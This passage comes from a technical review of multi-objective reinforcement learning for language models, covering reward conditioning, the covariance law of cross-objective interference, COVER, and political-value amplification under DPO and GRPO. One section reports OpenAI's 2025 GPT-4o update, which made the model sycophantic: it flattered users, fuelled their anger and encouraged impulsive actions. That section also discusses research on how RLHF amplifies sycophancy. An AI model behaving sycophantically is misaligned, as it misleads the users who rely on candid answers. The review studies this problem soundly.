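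The choice of reward usually affected accuracy more than the choice of algorithm. At weights below 1, conditioning the reward added 1.7 to 2.2 points with either algorithm, while switching from GRPO to GDPO changed accuracy by less than a point. At a weight of 1, the conditioned reward added 1.6 points with GDPO but nothing with GRPO. Some of the improvement came from allowing longer answers.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from training runs, likewise recommends giving secondary rewards only when the answer is correct. It reports that four variants of GDPO failed to beat a single reward that followed this rule. Two of the four runs had technical failures, so they are weak evidence against GDPO itself.

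Conditioning works well for length because a short wrong answer is rarely useful. It is harder to apply to helpfulness and safety. If answers were rewarded for safety only when they were helpful, the refusal to advise on the wasps' nest would get no reward, even when refusing was right. Rewarding helpfulness only in safe answers would require someone to set a safety threshold, and an answer just below it would get no credit for being helpful.

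## Why improving a combined score can damage one objective

Training on a combined score can improve some objectives while others get worse, even as the total rises. When GRPO trained a model to write readable Japanese translations, for example, the sum of the readability and accuracy rewards rose while accuracy fell. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang call this cross-objective interference. They derive a rule for when it should happen and test nine ways of combining objectives.

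### The covariance law

Suppose training takes one small step towards a higher combined score s, with a KL penalty for moving away from the current policy. By the same closed-form solution as in RLHF, the step multiplies each response's probability by exp(ηs) and rescales the results, where η is the size of the step. When η is small, this multiplies each probability by about 1 + η(s − s̄), where s̄ is the policy's average score. Responses that score above average become more likely and the others less likely. Averaging one objective's reward, r, over the new probabilities gives

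change in average r ≈ η · Cov(r, s)

The objective improves if its covariance with the combined score is positive, meaning that responses that do well on the objective also tend to have high combined scores, and gets worse if the covariance is negative. The combined score rises in both cases because its covariance with itself is its variance, which is never negative.

With a weight of w on accuracy and 1 − w on brevity, accuracy's covariance with the combined score is

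w · Var(accuracy) + (1 − w) · Cov(accuracy, brevity)

Suppose half of a model's answers to a mathematics question are long and always correct, and the other half are short and correct 60 per cent of the time. A correct answer earns 1 for accuracy and a short one earns 1 for brevity. Overall, 80 per cent of answers are correct, so the variance of the accuracy score is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Its covariance with the brevity score is −0.10, because 30 per cent of answers are both correct and short, whereas 40 per cent would be if the two were unrelated.

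Equal weights on accuracy and brevity give 0.5 × 0.16 − 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.03, so accuracy rises. Weights of 0.3 on accuracy and 0.7 on brevity give 0.3 × 0.16 − 0.7 × 0.10 = −0.022, so accuracy falls. Accuracy falls whenever its weight is below about 0.385.

### Why the sign can change during training

The covariance depends on the current policy's responses, so it changes as the policy changes. Suppose a model has no short correct answer to a harder question, and the weights are again 0.3 and 0.7. The table shows how often the model gives each kind of response as training repeats the exponential update.

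| Response | Combined score | At the start | When accuracy peaks | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and wrong | 0 | 80.0% | 43.6% | 1.4% |
| Long and correct | 0.3 | 15.0% | 23.7% | 5.1% |
| Short and wrong | 0.7 | 5.0% | 32.7% | 93.5% |

The average score starts at 0.08, so correct answers, which score 0.3, become more common at first. Short wrong answers score higher, so they spread faster and raise the average. Once the average passes 0.3, correct answers fall below it and start to disappear, even though the rewards and weights haven't changed.

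Because the set of achievable average scores is convex, every compromise on the Pareto front is optimal for some weighting of the objectives. Training toward that compromise can still lower the score on one objective along the way.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves an exact version of the law for any amount of training. When a policy moves from the reference policy to the RLHF solution for a reward r, the average of any measure of its behaviour changes by the covariance of that measure with exp(r/β), divided by the average of exp(r/β). The exponential gives the highest rewards more influence, so rare responses with very high rewards can move the average in the opposite direction from a small training step. DPO has the same ideal solution, so the result also applies to DPO's optimum, with the implicit reward as r.

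### Extending the law to GRPO

To account for GRPO's advantages and clipping, Lu and Jiang replace s in the law with an average over the response's tokens. Each token contributes the response's advantage times the token's probability ratio ρ, or zero if the token is clipped. They prove that, for an idealised gradient update, an objective that would improve without clipping does not get worse if clipping removes a small enough part of the update.

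Dividing by the group's standard deviation can't change the sign of the covariance between the combined score and an objective's reward on a single prompt, but it does change how much each prompt counts in the average. GRPO could therefore harm an objective that would have improved without the division. Normalising each reward separately, as GDPO and MO-GRPO do, prevents a negative covariance on any prompt when there are two equally weighted rewards, but not when there are three.

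### Nine algorithms tested

Lu and Jiang ran their main experiments with REINFORCE++, a simpler reinforcement-learning method, without clipping. They then repeated the main mathematics experiment with GRPO. They did not test DPO.

The experiments covered nine models, four with 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters and five with 7 or 8 billion, though not every model was trained on every task. The tasks were mathematics (MATH-500 and GSM8K), following instructions (IFEval), coding (MBPP), safety (PKU-SafeRLHF) and summarising news (XSum). The table describes the nine algorithms and gives their IFEval results for an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained with REINFORCE++. The helpfulness reward counted words, up to 150, so it conflicted with conciseness.

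| Algorithm | How it balances the objectives | Instructions followed | Helpfulness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Fixed, equal weights | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Dynamic | More weight on objectives with large gradients that also help the others | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Lagrangian | Maximises one objective, with more weight on any other that misses its target | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
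| Tchebycheff, smoothed | More weight on objectives far from their best score | 0.24 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| PAMA | A version of MGDA for language models | 0.26 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| MGDA | Looks for a step that improves every objective | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| GradNorm | Evens out gradient sizes, allowing for how fast each objective is learned | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Nash-MTL | Sets weights as if the objectives were bargaining | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.96 |
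| FAMO | Adjusts weights by how fast each loss is falling | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The Tchebycheff model produced one-token responses, while the PAMA model produced responses of the maximum length. None of the more elaborate algorithms was clearly better than equal weights on all three objectives.

On MATH-500, the model earned rewards for a correct answer, a clear layout and a response shorter than the average of all its training responses so far. Lu and Jiang counted interference when one objective improved while another fell from its peak by more than 15 per cent of its range and by more than random variation. They compared their own method with the nine above on three small models.

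With REINFORCE++, accuracy suffered in 18 of 20 runs on the two Qwen2.5-1.5B models but in only one of ten on Qwen3-1.7B. With GRPO, interference occurred in 19 or 20 of the 20 Qwen2.5 runs (the paper gives both figures) and in one of the ten Qwen3 runs.

A model's accuracy can fall from its peak and still end higher than it started. With equal weights and REINFORCE++, the base Qwen2.5 model's accuracy rose from 2 per cent to about 50 and then fell to 36. The instruction-tuned version began at 48 per cent. Under every method except PAMA, its accuracy peaked at 53 to 58 per cent and ended at 38 to 46, below where it started.

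Lu and Jiang also trained the base model only for accuracy, to check whether reinforcement learning alone caused the decline. Accuracy fell 6 points from its peak to 53.5 per cent, compared with a 14-point fall when the model trained on all three rewards, so most of the decline came from combining the objectives.

The conciseness reward was unusually aggressive. It compared each response with the model's own past responses, so a response of almost any length could earn more reward by being shorter. The base Qwen2.5 model's responses shrank from 989 tokens to 113. On the coding task, programs shrank from 73 tokens to 19 and the pass rate fell from 56.5 to 42.4 per cent. A fixed length limit might have done less harm.

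The results are also weak evidence about safety. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the harmlessness score was already 0.999 before training, because the classifier detected toxic language rather than dangerous advice. The score could hardly improve, and a polite answer with dangerous instructions could still score well.

### Accuracy can fall despite a positive covariance

The experiments only partly support the law. On IFEval, helpfulness had a negative covariance with the combined score on 42 per cent of prompts and ended slightly below its starting value. But on MATH-500, accuracy fell from 50 to 36 per cent even though its covariance with the combined score was negative on fewer than 1 per cent of prompts. On XSum, the coverage score, which measures how much of a reference summary's wording the model reproduces, collapsed even though its covariance was negative on only 2 per cent of prompts.

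Lu and Jiang say these mismatches arise because the law describes only a single step. That is not a full explanation, because if each of many small steps raised accuracy, accuracy would also rise overall. The law also assumes that the model can change its responses to one prompt without affecting its responses to others, but a real network uses the same parameters for all prompts.

Hard questions are a plausible cause of the loss in accuracy. If every sampled answer to a question is wrong, accuracy does not vary, so its covariance with the combined score is zero rather than negative. The shortest wrong answer still gets the highest reward, and the model may start writing short answers to questions it could have solved with more working.

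A result in *OrderGrad* (2026) fits this explanation. The experiment trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on a reward of 1 for a correct answer minus a length penalty of at most 0.2. Every correct answer therefore scored at least 0.8, and no wrong answer scored above zero. Yet the model performed poorly and its outputs collapsed. When all the answers in a group are wrong, their rewards differ only through the length penalty, and GRPO's normalisation enlarges even slight differences. The OrderGrad method applies the correctness reward to the best responses and the length penalty to the longest ones. This greatly shortened responses with little loss of success over repeated attempts.

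Lu and Jiang found no persistent conflict between the objectives' gradients that would explain the decline either. The gradients were mostly close to perpendicular during training. In *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026) trained one model on mathematics, coding, question answering and creative writing, and found that whole-model gradients could be nearly perpendicular even when training in one area damaged another. The damage was concentrated in small, partly overlapping sets of changes. Undoing selected changes, within a budget of 9.8 per cent, recovered 57.4 per cent of the mathematical accuracy lost to training on question answering. A measurement over the whole network can therefore miss a conflict in a small part of it.

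### Why some models suffer more

Lu and Jiang think the difference between models lies in how easily each can improve its combined score. Training follows the local slope of the score. If the slope is flat only at the highest score, training will get there, but a flat region at a lower score can stop it early. A language model could get stuck this way with a policy that earns the easy rewards for brevity and layout but gets few answers right.

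The formula gives the minimum steepness of the slope when the model is far from the best score. It predicts easier training if the model already gives the best response fairly often, that response scores well, and the updates for its individual tokens reinforce each other. Training on the same reward could therefore succeed with one model and stall with another.

This account remains untested because the quantities in the formula take too much computation to calculate for a modern language model. Lu and Jiang also acknowledge that an individual objective could still get worse on the way to the best combined score.

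The theorem's guarantee also can never apply, because it requires the formula to give a positive number and its assumptions make that impossible. The assumptions keep every token's probability below 1 − ε, so a response of L tokens has a probability of at most (1 − ε)^L. The positive term in the formula is then at most about 1/(2√L) times the term subtracted from it. The three factors may still matter, but the theorem does not show that they explain the difference between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.

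Response length may offer a simpler explanation. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 31 to 80 per cent while its responses shortened from about 1,900 tokens to 650. The other four models of similar size ended at about 100 tokens, and all of them lost accuracy from their peak or their starting point. Ministral-8B, for example, fell from 74 to 51 per cent. Qwen3 may have done better because its responses stayed long enough to include its working, but this doesn't explain why they stopped shortening sooner than the other models' did. The OrderGrad result shows that improving a combined score can damage one objective in Qwen3 models too.

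### Adjusting the weights during training

With fixed weights, training keeps the same emphasis on an objective even after it no longer needs improvement. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* proposes two ways to adjust training as it proceeds.

The first method keeps the developer's weights but multiplies the whole reward by a factor between 0.5 and 2. The factor is larger when the latest version of the model extends the set of best compromises found so far. In standard GRPO, this factor should have no effect, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels any common multiplier. The accuracy differences reported under GRPO, from −0.7 to +1.8 points, are therefore probably mostly noise.

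The second method, called "Dynamic" in the nine-way test, changes the weights themselves. It multiplies each objective's weight by the exponential of a score that is high when the objective's gradient is large and points in a similar direction to the others. In the original experiments on Qwen3-8B and MATH-500, the weight on conciseness soon fell from a third to about 0.2, and most of the lost weight went to accuracy. The next table compares this method against equal weighting, averaged over the best compromises from each training run. RLOO is another reinforcement-learning algorithm that scores several responses against each other.

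| Training | Weights | Accuracy | Tokens | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Equal | 83.0% | 861 | 0.96 |
| GRPO | Dynamic | 83.6% | 650 | 0.98 |
| REINFORCE | Equal | 76.0% | 1,336 | 0.85 |
| REINFORCE | Dynamic | 80.2% | 1,202 | 0.87 |
| RLOO | Equal | 82.0% | 847 | 0.94 |
| RLOO | Dynamic | 82.0% | 701 | 0.98 |

Under GRPO the main benefit was shorter responses, since accuracy barely changed. The paper also reports limited gains on Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, where shorter responses consistently meant lower accuracy.

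The later test confirmed that weakness. On the base Qwen2.5-1.5B model, accuracy ended at 36.1 per cent with dynamic weights and 35.9 per cent with equal weights. On Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy with dynamic weights fell from 67 to 51 per cent. The method had looked best on a Qwen3 model, and Qwen3 was the model family least affected by interference in Lu and Jiang's tests.

### COVER and its limits

Lu and Jiang's method, covariance-floor enforced reweighting (COVER), uses the covariance law as a warning signal. It keeps a running average of the covariance between each objective's reward and the advantage weights. If the average falls below a chosen target, COVER raises that objective's weight, with larger increases for larger shortfalls. It never lowers a weight directly, though raising one reduces the others' share of the total.

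The table gives results for the base Qwen2.5-1.5B model on MATH-500, trained with REINFORCE++ and averaged over three runs.

| Target for accuracy | Final accuracy | Accuracy's final share of the weight | Conciseness | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (equal weights) | 35.8% | 33% | 0.96 | 116 |
| 0.15 | 35.1% | 38% | 0.98 | 106 |
| 0.20 | 38.9% | 46% | 0.95 | 118 |
| 0.30 | 38.3% | 61% | 0.86 | 142 |
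| 0.40 | 43.5% | 74% | 0.86 | 189 |

The best result, a rise from 35.8 to 43.5 per cent, needed a covariance target of 0.40. At the default target of 0.15, COVER did no better than equal weights. The covariance usually lay between 0.05 and 0.16 and never reached 0.20, so with targets of 0.20 or more, COVER raised the weight on accuracy at every step, whether or not there was a problem. A planned schedule of rising weights might have worked equally well. The improvement also had the drawback of longer responses.

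Lu and Jiang report a clearer success for COVER on Qwen3-1.7B with REINFORCE++, although from single runs. With equal weights, accuracy fell 20 points from its peak, but with COVER it fell only 4 and finished at 65 per cent. With GRPO, however, COVER only matched equal weights on all three models. On Qwen2.5-7B, the target of 0.40 that worked best on the smaller model made the early decline worse, while a target of 0.10 reduced it.

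COVER also reacts too slowly to a sudden collapse. On XSum, summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4. Coverage ended at 0.05 with or without COVER, even though COVER eventually gave it 68 per cent of the weight.

### The GPT-4o sycophancy update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later.

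The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the influence of its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Users sometimes prefer responses that agree with them, so the new reward probably encouraged sycophancy.

The covariance law shows how this could happen without any change to the main reward. Suppose candour has a covariance of 0.05 with the main reward and −0.08 with user ratings. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI did not publish the real ones. If the main reward has 80 per cent of the weight and user ratings have 20 per cent, candour's covariance with the combined reward is 0.04 − 0.016 = 0.024, so candour increases. If the two have equal weight, it is 0.025 − 0.04 = −0.015, so candour declines.

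Shapira and colleagues apply the law to sycophancy. With light training, a model agrees more often with users' false beliefs if agreeing responses earn a higher average reward than correcting ones. In their experiments, such reward gaps were common and changed the model's behaviour in every configuration they tried. They propose penalising agreement in the reward just enough to stop sycophancy from increasing.

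OpenAI's usual checks missed the problem. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the update. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. User approval was both a training signal and a reason to release the model, so the trial was poorly suited to revealing the harm of training for approval.

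OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said that other changes, including how the model used memory, may have contributed. It described the training as reinforcement learning with several weighted reward signals but did not name the algorithm. The case illustrates the risk of combining rewards but is not a test of GRPO or DPO.

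## Experiments on conflicting values and multi-objective decisions

Two studies have trained models with both DPO and GRPO on the same data about human values. In one, DPO reduced toxicity far more than GRPO did. In the other, DPO exaggerated the opinions of whichever group supplied most of the data more than GRPO did. These findings are consistent, because in both studies DPO moved the models further from where they started.

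### Toxicity and emotional awareness

For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five responses to gender-related prompts for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. Together they gave 27,375 ratings of 1,761 responses. An uncensored model wrote the responses, sometimes after being told to answer as an empathetic person or as someone who believes in patriarchy.

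Raters disagreed on 85 per cent of the responses, although this figure counts a difference between "agree" and "strongly agree" as a disagreement. The qualities could also conflict, as raters found 21 per cent of the emotionally aware responses toxic.

Ali and colleagues then trained seven uncensored models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers for toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, and for emotional awareness, as either 0 or 1. The table gives the average change from the untrained models. The toxicity figure for training on emotional awareness alone is calculated from differences that the paper reports.

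| Training | Change in toxicity | Change in emotional awareness |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, toxicity ratings only | −0.243 | +0.068 |
| DPO, emotional awareness ratings only | −0.146 | +0.083 |
| DPO, both | −0.159 | +0.084 |
| GRPO, both | −0.020 | +0.029 |

Training for either lower toxicity or greater emotional awareness also improved the other. The three DPO versions did not differ significantly in emotional awareness. Because the two goals mostly supported each other, this test provides little evidence about which algorithm handles conflicting goals better.

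DPO on both sets of ratings reduced toxicity less than DPO on the toxicity ratings alone, which is the only sign of a trade-off. Ali and colleagues pooled the preference pairs for toxicity and emotional awareness into one dataset. Pairs with opposite labels may have cancelled each other out, or the emotional awareness pairs may have diluted the toxicity pairs. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

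### Doubts about the GRPO reward

DPO appears much more effective than GRPO, with about eight times the effect on toxicity and three times the effect on emotional awareness. However, the GRPO reward raises a problem. It scores how strongly a rater agrees that a response is toxic, from 1 for "strongly disagree" through 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 to 0 for "strongly agree". The scale is reversed for emotional awareness.

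People had rated only the 1,761 existing responses, but GRPO needs scores for new ones. Ali and colleagues do not explain how the new responses got their ratings. If every new response received the rating of an existing response to the same prompt, all the rewards in a group would be equal and the model would learn nothing from the ratings. A reward model fitted to the ratings would avoid this, but the results would depend on its accuracy.

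Results in the paper's appendix suggest that GRPO hardly changed the models. Ali and colleagues gave each model 1,000 questions from the MMLU exam. After GRPO, no model's accuracy changed by more than 0.2 percentage points, or two questions. After DPO on the same two qualities, accuracy changed by up to 2.2 points. This evidence is indirect, because a model's tone can change without affecting its exam results. Still, the comparison probably shows that the models learned very little under one GRPO set-up, and a better reward might have closed much of the gap.

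### What to do with ratings that disagree

Ali and colleagues also compared five ways of preparing the toxicity ratings for DPO.

| Ratings used | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All of them | −0.242 |
| The average for each response | −0.229 |
| The majority's rating | −0.158 |
| One rater's, chosen at random | −0.146 |
| Only responses on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

They conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that majority voting suppresses minority views. The figures support a narrower claim, because averaging the ratings worked about as well as keeping them all, even though it also leaves only one rating for each response.

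Majority voting was also unusually noisy here. Each response had about three raters and five possible ratings, so often no rating had a majority. Ali and colleagues broke ties at random, such as when a response had only two raters and they disagreed. This may be why the majority's rating did little better than a random rater's. Requiring full agreement left far fewer examples to train on. Discarding ratings clearly hurt the results, but a larger fall in toxicity does not show that the trained models reflected minority views.

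In a related test, Ali and colleagues compared five-point ratings, which reduced toxicity by 0.242, with yes-or-no ratings, which reduced it by 0.198. They made the yes-or-no version by merging the five-point ratings and dropping the neutral ones, so it also had less data.

The choice of rater group made a smaller difference. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness by 0.049, and training on White raters' ratings instead of Black raters' raised it by 0.046. But the emotional awareness scores came from GPT-4o-mini, so a group whose judgements resemble GPT-4o-mini's would appear to produce better models, even if other groups had an equally good but different idea of emotional awareness.

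### Measuring how training exaggerates a majority

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, built a dataset of conflicting views from multiple-choice questions in Pew Research Center surveys. They compared Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people who had no more than a high school education, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. They kept only questions on which the two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale, and trained on half of these questions, each reworded in 25 ways.

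Each comparison used eleven datasets, in which one group's answers made up 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100 per cent of the examples. The base models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B, which have 7 or 8 billion parameters. Training began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model imitates example answers, and then either stopped or continued with DPO, GRPO or both, in either order. The last stage used one of these datasets, and any earlier stage used an even mixture.

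The agreement score is the share of a model's answers that match one group's most common answer, counting only answers that match either group's. The amplification score is the agreement score for the larger group minus that group's share of the data, in percentage points. If Democratic answers make up 70 per cent of the data and the model's agreement score for Democrats is 90 per cent, the amplification score is 20 points.

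The next table averages the scores over the three models, the three pairs of groups and the eight uneven mixtures between 10 and 90 per cent. The highest possible average is 25 points. A model that stayed evenly split regardless of the data would score −25.

| Order of training | Average amplification | Range across models and groups |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 15.4 | 13.2 to 17.3 |
| SFT, DPO | 16.5 | 13.6 to 18.0 |
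| SFT, GRPO | 8.9 | 1.1 to 15.2 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | 4.4 | 0.2 to 8.4 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | 12.9 | −5.7 to 17.6 |

These scores are for the questions covered in training, in their original wording. On the other half of the questions, the average score was between −5 and −10 points for every order of training. The models' leanings carried over to new questions, but more weakly than in the data.

Part of the amplification comes from how the score counts answers. Suppose 60 per cent of the training examples for every question give the Democratic answer. A model that reproduces this mixture perfectly gives that answer with a probability of 60 per cent. But the score counts only each question's most probable answer, which is always the Democratic one, so agreement is 100 per cent and amplification is 40 points.

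Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis with the models' full probabilities. Amplification fell, most of all for SFT, but did not disappear. They warn that the ranking of the training orders depends on the measure. The alternative measure has a similar weakness, because it compares the model with the two groups' actual survey answers, which are often close to each other. If 55 per cent of Democrats and 45 per cent of Republicans choose the first of two answers, a model that gives it 60 per cent probability counts as entirely Democratic.

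The evidence for real amplification is stronger for DPO, because DPO made models much more certain of their answers. On a scale from 0 (all options equally likely) to 1 (complete certainty), models trained on an even mixture reached about 0.7 after SFT and DPO, but less than 0.25 after SFT alone. This fits the earlier calculation in which DPO turns a 70 per cent majority into near-certainty.

Asking the models to write out their reasoning before answering largely removed the amplification. Agreement then roughly followed the mixture in the data.

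### Why GRPO amplified less

In this experiment, GRPO's reward depended on a target answer drawn at random each time a question came up. If 70 per cent of the data was Democratic, the target was the Democratic answer 70 per cent of the time and the Republican answer otherwise. The model wrote eight responses, all scored against the same target. A response that chose the target got between 0.7 and 1, depending on its wording, and one that chose another option got 0. There was no KL penalty.

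Under this reward, the more frequent target has a positive average advantage no matter how often the model already gives it. With enough training and varied samples, a model trained with GRPO would therefore eventually give the majority's answer every time, which is the maximum amplification. The scores are low because training stopped well before that point.

Liu and colleagues suggest that GRPO slows down when its sampled responses choose the same option. If a model chooses one option 99 per cent of the time, all eight responses choose it in 92 per cent of groups. Their rewards are then nearly identical, and the model learns almost nothing about which option to choose. DPO makes models very certain, so a GRPO stage after DPO samples few varied responses, and that order produced the least amplification. When DPO came last, amplification was strong again, because DPO does not need varied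 samples from the model.

### Why balanced data did not remove a leaning

Liu and colleagues tested whether further training on an even mixture of two groups' answers can balance a model that already leans towards one group. They first used SFT to give Llama-3.1-8B eleven different political leanings. The two most extreme versions at first agreed with Democrats on 0 and 98 per cent of questions. For these two, the table gives the share of opposing answers in the new data that brought agreement to roughly even (40 to 60 per cent).

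| Further training | Model that began Republican | Model that began Democratic |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 50% | 50% |
| DPO | 70% | Between 60% and 70% |
| GRPO | Never reached | 80% or more |

A second round of SFT on nearly balanced data removed any political leaning. DPO on balanced data left models close to where they had started. With GRPO, the Republican model remained Republican even when only the Democratic answer was rewarded.

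The loss functions explain most of this. SFT's loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the data, whatever the starting model. DPO's ideal result also depends on the starting model's odds, and an even mixture leaves those odds unchanged. With β at 0.1, the value used in this experiment, data with 60 per cent opposing answers multiplies the odds of the opposing answer by 58, and data with 80 per cent multiplies them by about a million. Real training need not reach this ideal result, but the Republican model followed the pattern. It stayed Republican at 60 per cent, became roughly neutral at 70 and turned Democratic at 80.

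With balanced data, each answer is the target half the time, so GRPO gives both an average advantage of zero. The Republican model also almost never produced a Democratic answer for GRPO to reward, so changing the target made no difference.

Combining the methods made an even split harder to restore. Liu and colleagues tried 33 starting leanings across the three base models. In 17 of these cases, no mixture in the last stage restored an even split when DPO came before GRPO. With GRPO before DPO, the same was true in 10 cases, ranging from none with OLMo to seven of eleven with Qwen. SDG-style training, with DPO first, had amplified new data least, so a method that responds weakly to an imbalance can also respond weakly to attempts to correct it.

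Even a successful reversal could be shallow. After DPO had turned the Republican model Democratic, Liu and colleagues undid half of DPO's change to its parameters. On questions where the model had been agreeing with Democrats, 94 per cent of its answers switched back to the Republican one.

Leanings can also pass to other models. Liu and colleagues trained smaller models on the answers that a model with a political, educational or religious leaning gave to questions about mathematics, general knowledge and common sense. None of these were opinion questions, yet the smaller models picked up some of the leaning in every combination tested.

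### Moving further can help or harm

Ali and colleagues counted any fall in toxicity as an improvement, so DPO scored better because it changed the models more. The same tendency counted against DPO in tests by Liu and colleagues, who treated movement beyond the mixture in the data as a fault. Models in those tests entered the last stage near an even split and ended, on average, about 42 points from it after SFT and DPO, compared with 34 after SFT and GRPO.

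Neither experiment shows that DPO must move models further than GRPO does. One used a doubtful GRPO reward, the other used responses that lacked variety, and neither compared the methods after equal change from the reference policy. Such a comparison would show whether one algorithm gives a better balance between objectives or only learns faster with the chosen settings.

Together, the results also give less reason to expect that keeping every rating will protect minorities. A Borda count over two answers still favours the one with more labels, and DPO can then exaggerate its lead.

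### Recommending exercises to students

Other experiments involve planning, where one person may have several goals. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *IB-GRPO*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to recommend a sequence of 5, 10 or 20 topics for a student to practise. The model had four objectives:

- a large gain between a test before the exercises and a test after them
- a suitable level of difficulty
- the requested length
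- variety among the sequences suggested for the same student

The gain is the fraction of the possible improvement that a student achieves, so a student who goes from 40 to 70 marks out of 100 scores 0.5. The target difficulty comes from past sequences that produced gains above 0.9 for students of similar ability.

These objectives only partly conflict. Since the difficulty target comes from successful sequences, following it should usually help students learn. In tests of up to 20 topics, rewarding suitable difficulty improved learning, especially in long sequences. Variety conflicts with learning more than difficulty does. Random sequences were highly varied, but students learned very little from them.

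The model first imitated sequences found by a search algorithm and by older reinforcement-learning systems. It then trained with a version of GRPO that compares the eight sequences in a group on all four objectives. For two sequences i and j, let I(j, i) be the largest amount by which i beats j on any objective. The fitness of i is

fitness(i) = − sum over every other j of exp(−I(j, i) / κ)

where κ is 0.05. If j is better than i on every objective, I(j, i) is negative, the exponential is large and i loses a lot of fitness. If i beats j clearly on even one objective, j costs it almost nothing. GRPO then normalises the fitness values within the group in the usual way.

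An example with three sequences and two objectives shows how this differs from adding the scores:

| Sequence | Learning | Variety | Advantage from the sum | Advantage from fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective but repetitive | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.71 | 0.73 |
| Balanced | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.41 | 0.69 |
| Balanced but slightly worse | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.71 | −1.41 |

The last sequence is worse than the balanced one on both objectives, and IB-GRPO penalises it heavily. Adding the scores would give it the same total as the repetitive sequence, even though the repetitive sequence teaches the most. But IB-GRPO also scores the repetitive and balanced sequences almost equally, regardless of which one a teacher would prefer. It can give a high score to a response that excels on one objective, no matter how poorly that response does on the others.

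Wang and colleagues say their method avoids choosing weights by hand, but it still gives each sequence a single number, and the scales of the rewards act as hidden weights. Rescaling the variety score from 0–1 to 0–2 would double every difference in variety and change which sequences the method favours.

The next table gives the average learning gain for students simulated from two educational datasets, Junyi and ASSIST09, and the gain from the best competing method in the main comparison.

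| Length | Junyi, IB-GRPO | Junyi, best other | ASSIST09, IB-GRPO | ASSIST09, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| 20 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

IB-GRPO came first every time, by a wide margin on Junyi and a much smaller one on ASSIST09. It differed from the competing methods in many ways, including its underlying model and the examples it first imitated, so these results do not isolate the benefit of the fitness formula. The strongest competitors on Junyi at lengths 10 and 20 were the two built on language models, and Wang and colleagues copied the figures for both from earlier papers. The experiments also simulated students with a network that predicts answers from past records, and real students may respond differently.

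A fairer comparison kept the model and training the same and changed only how the four rewards were converted into an advantage. GDPO normalises each reward separately, while another method uses hypervolume, the region of possible scores that a set of responses dominates. Both often met the length requirement but did worse than IB-GRPO on suitable difficulty and variety. But Wang and colleagues show this result only in a chart that rescales each quality from 0 to 1 across the methods, which can make a small difference look large.

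### Agents with several goals

An agent is a model that takes a series of actions, such as searching the web or running a program. Research on agents with several goals includes training new behaviour, searching for better instructions and testing finished models. Only the training studies provide much evidence about a training method.

*Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026) uses multi-objective reinforcement learning to train agents to answer correctly and use tools efficiently. Training first varies the emphasis between these two goals to explore different trade-offs. It then favours behaviour that Pareto-dominates the alternatives, until no small change would improve both accuracy and efficiency. The paper reports a better trade-off than single-objective and multi-objective methods. As with MGDA for DPO, the resulting trade-off may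 not be the one a user would choose.

*MOAE* (2026) keeps the model's parameters frozen, so it involves no DPO or GRPO training. It searches over the policies that govern how an agent plans, when it calls tools, how it checks its work and when it stops. The search scores each complete run on every objective and keeps versions of the agent with different trade-offs. A developer could therefore have both a fast version and a more careful one without retraining the model.

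*FM-Bench* (2026) only tests finished models. Each model manages a simulated football club for twenty in-game years under four demands, and a fixed program calculates the score without an AI judge. Every frontier model completed the twenty years, but simple scripts that ignored events could not. Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at about 95 per cent of the result of a reference player with privileged information.

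FM-Bench gives each model one overall score and also shows which demands the model met and what it was doing when it failed. The breakdown distinguishes a model that handles every demand fairly well from one that does very well on some and poorly on others. The models differ in far more than their preference training, so a high score cannot be attributed to DPO or GRPO.

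## Methods that keep objectives separate or adjustable

Most of the methods described so far require someone to set the balance between objectives before training. A developer who doesn't know the right weights can instead set minimum levels for some objectives and maximise another, or train a steerable policy, which is a model or family of models whose balance users choose after training.

### Floors instead of weights

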